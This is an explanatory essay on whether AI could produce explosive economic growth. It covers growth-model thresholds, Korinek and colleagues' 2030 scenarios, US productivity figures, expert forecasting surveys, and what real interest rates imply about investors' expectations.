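Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate that computer hardware that matches the human brain's computing power costs about $15,000. At that price, and with AI software as efficient as the brain, their model gives growth above 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its output. If an artificial worker costs $45,000, the economy has to invest about 43% for the same growth, and at $150,000 it has to invest all of its output. The $15,000 covers only computing, although the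 model assumes AI replaces all labour, including plumbers and nurses. Robot bodies would raise the cost by an unknown amount.

Research adds a second loop. More capital supports more artificial researchers, their ideas raise output, and part of the output becomes more capital. Trammell and Korinek write this as:

output ∝ *A* × *K*^α

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−β) × *K*^ξ

Here *A* is the level of technology, α is the weight of capital in production, ξ is its weight in research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Since capital grows in line with output, *K* is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)). Substituting that into the second equation shows that growth speeds up if:

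ξ/(1 − α) > β

For the whole economy, research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that ξ would be about a third of β once machines did all the research. The condition then requires α to be above two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu get almost the same threshold, 0.68, from the same data.

Capital earns about 40% of American income, so automating research alone wouldn't meet the condition. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work, and by their figures these jobs account for about another 37%. If AI did all of that work, capital's share would rise to roughly 77%. By this calculation, AI could set off accelerating growth without any robots.

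However, the equations implicitly set σ at 1. If σ is 0.5, the physical work that people still do becomes a bottleneck, and the same AI produces a large one-off gain instead. This choice affects the forecast more than most disagreements about AI itself. The condition also does not specify dates, and growth that meets it can start slowly.

Automating research without production would have a smaller permanent effect. In Trammell and Korinek's version, it raises long-run growth in technology from a third to half of the population growth rate, a tiny increase. Technology could still advance in a burst first. They calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if the software were as good and as efficient as a brain. Some of these artificial researchers would presumably work on automating production.

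Land and raw materials would eventually slow growth, but less than people often assume, because they earn under 5% of income. If their supply is fixed and machines do everything else, growth settles at the growth rate of technology divided by the resource share of income. With technology improving by 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, the economy would grow by 20% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for human-made goods. They conclude that none clearly rules out explosive growth, but they warn against high confidence, partly because they are applying models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by the end of the century at "about even". Spreading that 50% evenly over the years to 2100 would give only about 5% for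 the seven years to the end of 2033, and they give no reason to expect such growth that early.

More recent models combine both sides' assumptions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and their co-authors also try to bring the two sides into one framework, in a paper Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. They aim to show what each view of AI implies for the economy, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Anthropic offers a public version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, in which anyone can change the inputs.

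The model divides the economy into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers. It either helps a worker with an affected task or does the task alone. Displaced workers look for jobs in the other occupations, and many take a long time to find one. Capital becomes more expensive as firms demand more of it.

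| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
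| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The extreme scenario would settle the growth bet almost four years before its deadline. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4% is nearly 17% as an ordinary percentage. With population growth taken into account, output per person would rise by about 16% in a year, just over the bet's threshold.

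To reach that point, the share of work done with AI has to grow from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% by the start of 2030, doubling about every nine and a half months. The substantial scenario needs a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest one every 28. AI also has to become much more useful on each task. If people used AI on 40% of the affected tasks instead of 60%, the productivity gain would be about a third smaller and growth would probably fall short of 15%.

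Capital has to keep up as well. Korinek and colleagues assume its supply is fairly flexible because they expect most of the new capital to be computing, which companies can build in a year or two. In their extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI. If supply were much less flexible, output would be 21% above the no-AI path instead of 32%, and the growth rate would fall to about 11%. The limits on chips, electricity and money described earlier make a less flexible supply a real concern.

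Some of the model's other omissions tend to make it understate growth. It has no robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research. AI doesn't change the share of output that goes to research, so it speeds research up only by making the economy bigger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% above its no-AI level. Better ideas don't lead to better AI in the model because the authors choose AI's path in advance, so an intelligence explosion at an AI company would have to be entered as a higher input. Korinek and colleagues describe their innovation effects as "likely a lower bound".

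The model also leaves out politics, financial crises and the drop in spending that might follow mass layoffs. These could matter a great deal in the extreme scenario, where capital income is 81% higher than in a world without AI but total labour income is barely different. With nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, governments would be under heavy pressure to slow AI down. A transfer of about 9% of output could restore cognitive workers' lost income, but no government has ever made one that large in response to a new technology.

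The paper supports a conditional forecast between Jones's and the accelerationists'. Even if AI able to do most cognitive work exists by 2030, output per person would jump 15% in a year before 2034 only if firms adopted the AI several times faster than they adopted computers, enough capital were available, and governments allowed it. Given such AI, a probability of about 10% seems reasonable, well above the historical starting odds of 3%. Someone who expects capable robots at the same time should go higher, because the 10% is low mostly due to a physical bottleneck that robots would remove.

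Growth of around 5% is much more likely. That would exceed the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom, and most people would notice it. When the team ran survey answers from American adults through the model, the median result was 5.3% growth. But those answers are evidence more about public opinion than about AI, and economists' own forecasts are lower.

### What the American figures show so far

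In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in the Financial Times that AI's gains were finally visible in the national figures. He estimated that American output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. New data had just shown that employers had added about 400,000 fewer jobs than first reported, while output had held up.

Brynjolfsson interprets this as the upturn of a J-curve. When firms adopt a major new technology, they spend years training people and reorganising work. Statisticians count the hours but mostly miss the value of what those hours create, so measured productivity dips at first and rises once the changes start to raise output. He has backed his optimism about productivity this decade with a bet against the economist Robert Gordon.

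The figures are weaker evidence than they look. A revision of 400,000 jobs is about 0.25% of American employment, so it can explain only about 0.25 points of a 1.3-point jump. Brynjolfsson also relied on a projection that output had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate, published shortly afterwards, was 1.4%. A government shutdown caused part of the shortfall, but a gap of that size can take more than half a point off growth over four quarters.

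AI use was also too limited to explain most of the jump. With the mid-2026 inputs from Korinek and colleagues, the productivity formula gives a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4%. Their fuller equations, which allow for extra capital, give a cumulative rise in output per worker of 0.6% to 1.3% since 2024. To account for Brynjolfsson's figures, AI would have had to add about 1.3% in 2025 alone. It could have contributed a few tenths of a percentage point, and even that would be several times Acemoglu's annual figure.

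Other economists attribute more growth to spending on AI than to its use. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Much of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count towards domestic output, so the net effect was smaller. Still, building a data centre raises output whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. Unlike growth from using AI, this growth ends when the spending stops rising.

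A single good year could also be due to chance, because output per hour often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year. The San Francisco Fed economists who compared AI with the early years of computing disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about timing.

The evidence on jobs is similarly mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. It found that since late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in a similar way. This is what one would expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge before it replaces experience. But the decline began when chatbots were new and still fairly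 weak, just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours.

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described AI's overall effect on the American labour market as "relatively muted". That offers little reassurance, because almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027, and the figures for 2026 would look about the same in each.

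Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Productivity statistics will probably be slow to show which scenario is unfolding. In the year to 2030, total factor productivity grows by 1.2% in the modest scenario and 2.3% in the substantial one, a gap that one unusual year could hide. The extreme scenario's 7.3% would be hard to miss. Surveys of AI use should distinguish the scenarios sooner. In the model, the share of American work done with AI at the start of 2028 would be about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and between 7% and 8% in the extreme one.

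## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

Forecasters who use growth models have to choose the inputs, and one way to do that is to find out what experts believe. News reports of a survey usually give the median answer, but a forecaster often learns more from who replied, how widely the answers varied, how the researchers worded the question and which AI models existed at the time.

In the most detailed survey of AI's economic effects, economists gave a very rapid AI scenario a 14% chance. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues ran the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026.

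### Who replied

Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) finished the survey. Some did not meet the criteria, which left 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 who worked on AI policy. The survey also included 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The economists who replied were younger than the invited group as a whole, had fewer citations and more often worked in Europe. The researchers had also invited a group of well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two from that group ended up in the sample. Weighting the replies by experience and continent made little difference to the growth forecasts.

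Weights can't correct for differences of opinion, though. The survey took about eight hours, so an economist with no interest in AI had a good reason to decline. Those who took part expected American growth of 2.5% a year, while eight of nine official and private forecasts were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The survey's length probably doesn't explain this gap. Experts on the institute's standing panel spent a median of only 44 minutes on each of its early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In February 2026 the panel's economists also forecast 2.5%. But both groups had agreed to answer questions about AI, so both may lean towards people who take it seriously.

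### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030.

- Slow: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI does almost all five-day software jobs, robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
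- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI can match people on cost and reliability, but it doesn't have to be in use. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. Opinions varied a lot within each group. A quarter of the economists put the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more.

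Everyone then forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets. The typical respondent saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above the higher figure in brackets.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
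| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |

The economists took AI into account when they forecast ordinary growth. They gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but thought that even AI able to do a week's programming would add little to growth. Their median growth forecast to 2029 was 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%.

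### What the growth forecasts cover

The 3.3% growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029, but the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so economists were mostly forecasting growth in the years before such AI would exist.

A five-year average can also hide one extraordinary year. If output grows by 2.4% in four of the years and by 15% in 2029, the average is about 4.8%, below the 5.5% that the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. So growth could come close to the growth bet's threshold in one year while the five-year average stayed within the economists' range.

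The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are more useful, since by then firms would have had at least fourteen years to adopt the AI. The median economist still expected only 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7%.

No respondent had to give a probability for 15% growth, and readers can't work one out from the published figures because the answer depends almost entirely on which curve they fit. A normal curve fitted to the economists' 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% puts the chance of average growth above 15% at roughly 1 in a million. A power law, which makes extreme values much less rare, can pass through the same median (3.5%) and 90th percentile (7.0%) and put the chance at about 1 in 60.

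Medians also don't show the minority who expect radical change. A quarter of the AI company staff and policy researchers gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for 2045 to 2049 in the rapid scenario. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which has a smaller share of economists, was also more open to fast growth. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid AI progress to bring 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

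### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and his colleagues asked whether economists disagree more about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To find out, they split up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean).

The researchers first fitted one normal curve to each economist's forecasts of overall growth and another to their forecasts for the rapid scenario. From these curves and the probability the economist gave the rapid scenario, they worked out what growth the economist must expect if that scenario doesn't happen. The result was mathematically impossible for 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, and the researchers left those out.

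Next they combined the curves. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. The variance of the growth rates produced this way has two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' means

Each part splits again into the uncertainty in one economist's mind and the differences between economists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these shares for growth:

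| Source of variation | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Hundreds of economists acknowledged this uncertainty in July 2026, according to *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Where economists disagree, they differ about fifty times as much over AI's effects as over its capabilities.

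That ratio needs care, because the last row of the table is the product of two things:

(difference in growth between the scenarios)² × variance in the probability economists give the rapid scenario

The published shares imply that the rapid scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, and that the economists' probabilities for it have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Multiplying 1² by 0.08² gives a variance of 0.0064. The total variance is about 2.2, so differences in those probabilities account for 0.3% of it.

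Disagreement about capabilities therefore explains little of the variance, mainly because these economists expect even the rapid scenario to add little to growth. If they expected it to add about seven points, and disagreed about the effects no more than they do now, the two kinds of disagreement would contribute equally. Karger and his colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters who expect rapid AI to add 6 and 3.6 points. For that pair, disagreement over which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement over growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%.

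The standing panel's February 2026 results fit this explanation. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the median in the main survey, but the two groups had the same overall growth forecast.

The calculation also obscures the forecasts that matter most for explosive growth, because the researchers capped growth at 10% to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the rest. The cap is reasonable for studying ordinary growth, but it treats someone who expects 30% the same as someone who expects 10%.

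### Cunningham's contrary reading

Karger and his colleagues were testing the economist Tom Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham based this on the published estimates he collects in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to 30% growth in GATE, a model from Epoch AI. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest estimates at nearly a quadrillion dollars over a decade.

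The list partly supports Cunningham. The low estimates mostly assume AI that helps with a minority of tasks, while the high ones assume AI that eventually does nearly everything. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises to about 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years. Their business-as-usual scenario uses the same framework but assumes there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do.

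Several of the low estimates also rely on Acemoglu's work. A study from the International Monetary Fund used his inputs almost unchanged. The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, and the European Central Bank's estimate uses his framework. Counting these and Acemoglu's own estimate as four separate opinions in favour of slow growth gives his calculation too much weight.

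However, a model's builder may not expect the result it produces. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't predict average American growth of 30% over the next ten years, partly because he has doubts about the model and partly because he expects the change to come later.

Cunningham compared models whose builders each chose how capable their AI would be, so differences in capability were bound to show up. Karger's team gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI, which removes most of those differences. Both findings can be right. Assumptions about AI's capabilities may explain why published models differ so much, while economists who imagine the same AI still disagree about its effects.

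### Whether respondents believed the rapid scenario

This reconciliation fails if the economists were not imagining the same AI, and some of their other answers are hard to explain under the rapid scenario as written. For 2050, around twenty years after AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks in that scenario, their median forecasts were 6% unemployment, 55% of adults in the labour force (down from 62.6% in 2025) and generative AI use in 62% of working hours.

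Economists' expectations about which occupations would grow by 2030 also changed little under the scenario, even though its AI outperforms all clerical workers and paralegals. This is weaker evidence, because each person ranked only ten occupations and the forecasts stopped at the start of 2030.

Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. According to the institute's summary of the survey, they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to leave work. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the late 2040s.

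An economist could take the scenario literally and still expect adoption to start slowly. The scenario requires only that AI cost no more than a person, and a firm saves nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same. But this argument also weakens with time, unless AI stops getting cheaper.

Written explanations show that some respondents changed the scenario, usually by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this had a limited effect on the results. But it could matter a great deal for growth, because physical work is the main bottleneck in models where AI does only office work. Two economists who made different assumptions about robotics would appear in the table to disagree about economics, when they disagreed about capabilities. That would move the result towards Cunningham's.

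The same descriptions had already caused confusion on the standing panel. One of the researchers reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while a critic considered it close to AGI.

The researchers also suspect that people stayed too close to the historical growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently. This would have affected every group and could help explain why even AI company staff and policy researchers forecast only 3.7% growth for 2025 to 2029 in the rapid scenario.

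Many respondents probably pictured AI much less capable than the rapid scenario describes. Their forecasts are good evidence about the effects of very useful AI, but weaker evidence about the effects of AI that can replace most workers. They are still a reason not to go much above the 10% probability suggested earlier for a 15% jump in output per person, given AI able to do most cognitive work. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, which should make such a jump easier, yet in almost every group the typical member expected growth within the range of past experience.

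### Surveys that ask for dates

For the largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the group's survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for the 13-year shift, although the second survey also covered a wider range of researchers. The 2116 date for full automation of labour also comes from the 2023 survey.

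The standing panel's 2050 date for AGI, discussed earlier, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update. The median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century.

The two surveys are too different to show that experts' expectations have barely moved since 2023. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, so the newer survey gives a later date for what should be an easier milestone. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research. Following the same people over time is a better way to measure a change of opinion.

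The institute did this with a question about AI's importance by 2040. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes for nine months in which AI improved quickly.

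In spring 2026 the experts gave AI an average 35% chance of reaching at least level 9. But in February the median expert on the same panel had given only a 10% chance that American growth would average more than 6% in 2045 to 2049. The answers probably differ because a list of great inventions and a chart of past growth put people in different frames of mind, though the experts may think AI could matter as much as farming without raising measured output very much. Anyone who quotes just one of these answers as "what experts think" is mostly reporting the effect of how the question was asked.

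Wording matters especially for small probabilities. In an earlier study by the institute, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Answers to a single survey question about 15% growth could depend just as much on wording.

### Answers that go out of date

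The panel's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's update expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person eight hours in 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. But by late 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means they succeed 50% of the time, and success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, they can already complete tasks of about seven hours 80% of the time.

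The economists answered even earlier, between October 2025 and February 2026, so the 14% probability they gave the rapid scenario is out of date. A forecaster can replace it with a newer estimate but keep the economists' forecasts of growth *within* the scenario, because those depend more on how economies absorb new technology, and much less new evidence about that has appeared in 2026.

### People with a stake in the outcome

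Some heads of AI companies have warned of much larger effects than the survey's respondents expected. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The median economist expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, and 6% even in the rapid scenario.

People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they may own shares that would become more valuable if they are right, and people who doubted AI's potential were less likely to apply for a job there. This self-selection would remain a problem even if every employee answered honestly and had nothing to gain. Agreement among people at AI companies is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

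High expectations are also found outside the industry, and not everyone in it shares them. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario, which includes AI finishing years of research in months, a higher probability than economists or superforecasters did. The AI company staff and policy researchers in that survey had the same overall growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 as the economists. However, the company staff who responded may be unrepresentative, since about 2,200 invitations produced only 30 completed surveys.

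Superforecasters offer a partial check, because most don't work for an AI company or own shares in one. Over the winter, they were more sceptical of the rapid scenario than the economists were. By the spring, they expected both the 8-hour horizon and AGI slightly earlier than the panel's experts did, so a financial interest in AI can't be the only reason people forecast early dates.

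## Reading market prices and prediction markets

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so prices might be better evidence than survey answers. But almost nothing investors can buy pays out specifically if growth becomes explosive, so forecasters usually have to infer investors' expectations from the prices of other assets.

### Why interest rates should rise

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to die before then. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest.

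Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate *r*. They will keep lending until the two choices are equally attractive:

value of a dollar now = (1 + *r*) × patience × chance of survival × value of a dollar next year

An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/consumption^γ, where γ measures how much people dislike having a lot in some years and little in others. For small rates, this gives a version of the Ramsey rule:

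*r* ≈ ρ + γ × *g* + δ

Here ρ is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and δ is the yearly risk of death. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, *g* is 2% and δ is 0, the real interest rate is about 3%. If *g* were 30%, the rate would be about 31%.

Hardly anybody is certain of 30% growth, so it is more useful to calculate how a chance of it would affect bond prices. Suppose growth stays at 2% for five years, and investors see some chance that it jumps to 30% for the next five. After such a boom they would be 3.4 times as rich as otherwise, so a dollar from a ten-year bond would be worth only 0.3 times as much to them. The bond's price is an average over the two cases. The table also shows the effect of the same chance of extinction within the ten years.

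| Chance investors give the event | Ten-year real rate if the event is explosive growth | Ten-year real rate if the event is extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

These effects are smaller than one might expect from the 31%. The bond keeps its full value if growth stays ordinary, so even a 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 1.6 percentage points. On a 30-year bond, a 20% chance of either event adds at most about three quarters of a point, because the expected loss is spread over more years.

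A brief boom would barely affect long-term interest rates. The growth bet requires roughly a single year of 15% growth. If investors saw a 10% chance of that, the ten-year rate would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Interest rates can therefore provide some evidence about sustained explosive growth, but very little about the bet.

### How closely rates follow growth

Chow and his co-authors tested the first half of the argument with inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts from 89 countries. In their regressions, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher, with an average of 0.53. Higher long-term real rates also tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

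The relationship is loose, with changes in expected growth explaining only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The average of 0.53 is also an estimate of γ. If γ is about a half, a 20% chance of explosive growth adds 1 percentage point to the ten-year rate instead of 1.6. All this evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, so applying it to 30% growth is a very long extrapolation.

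To support the claim that people would save less if they expected human extinction, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" cites studies of how individuals respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education. This is evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show that bond investors think about human extinction at all.

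### Real rates in late 2026

In early December 2026, ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In August, the 30-year bond had sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). But a similar bond paid 3.465% in October 2001, when few investors can have expected transformative AI.

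The economist Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, discussed these rates in March in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he considered within historical norms. He thought rates would be far higher if investors were confident of growth above 10% in the near future, but said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

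Turning 2.95% into a probability requires knowing what the rate would be without AI, and nobody knows that to within half a point. If it would be 2%, the example above implies a 13% chance of explosive growth. At 2.5% the implied chance is 6%, and at 3% it is zero.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026) tries to explain why the neutral real interest rate, which investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the rate during three-day windows around different kinds of news. News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none. Around AI model releases, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, and they call the overall rise a puzzle.

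The further increase in 2026 has more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch attributes it mostly to an inflation shock. Inflation-linked bonds protect their owners from inflation, but not from the higher real rates that central banks use to fight it. In late November, investors expected both the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to raise rates, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

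AI may be raising rates in a different way, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, and a Reuters columnist argues that AI spending and the productivity gains investors expect from it are already lifting yields. Borrowing on that scale is evidence that companies expect profits, but much weaker evidence that anybody expects 30% growth.

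### Why good news about AI might lower rates

The falls in yields around model releases are awkward for the interest-rate argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier.

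In the simplest model, each release on average lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity, which affect bond prices in the same way) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance. The drop in growth would wipe out most of what Americans normally expect. The drop in the yearly chance would mean that investors in 2022 saw at least a 2.9% chance of an extreme outcome every year, or almost 60% over 30 years. Neither is believable, so the simple model probably doesn't correctly explain why yields fell.

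Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if they gain most from AI, they may put some of the gains into safe bonds. Faster growth would also make American government debt easier to repay, though the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

Models of how people would save before transformative AI arrives disagree even about whether interest rates would rise or fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more capital when it arrives will control a larger share of the AI workers. Everybody therefore saves more, which would normally lower rates. But lending money earns no share of the AI workers, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. In the model, one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about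 3% without this competition for AI workers.

A later model by the same economist gives nearly the opposite result. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, so the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, and therefore save more.

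Economists' usual assumption that extra money matters less to richer people could also fail. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth brings better and new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy 50 extra years of healthy life in 2040 has an excellent reason to save. This objection applies only to growth, because people who expect extinction have no reason to save for the time after it.

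### Whether traders would notice

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023. They concluded from the low interest rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong, possibly because few bond traders had considered the question.

An investor who believes in explosive growth can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds short. But the market for US government bonds is one of the most liquid in the world, so a few such investors can't move prices for long. An investor may also have to hold the position for years, and if it pays off only after the transformation, they will get the money when they need it least.

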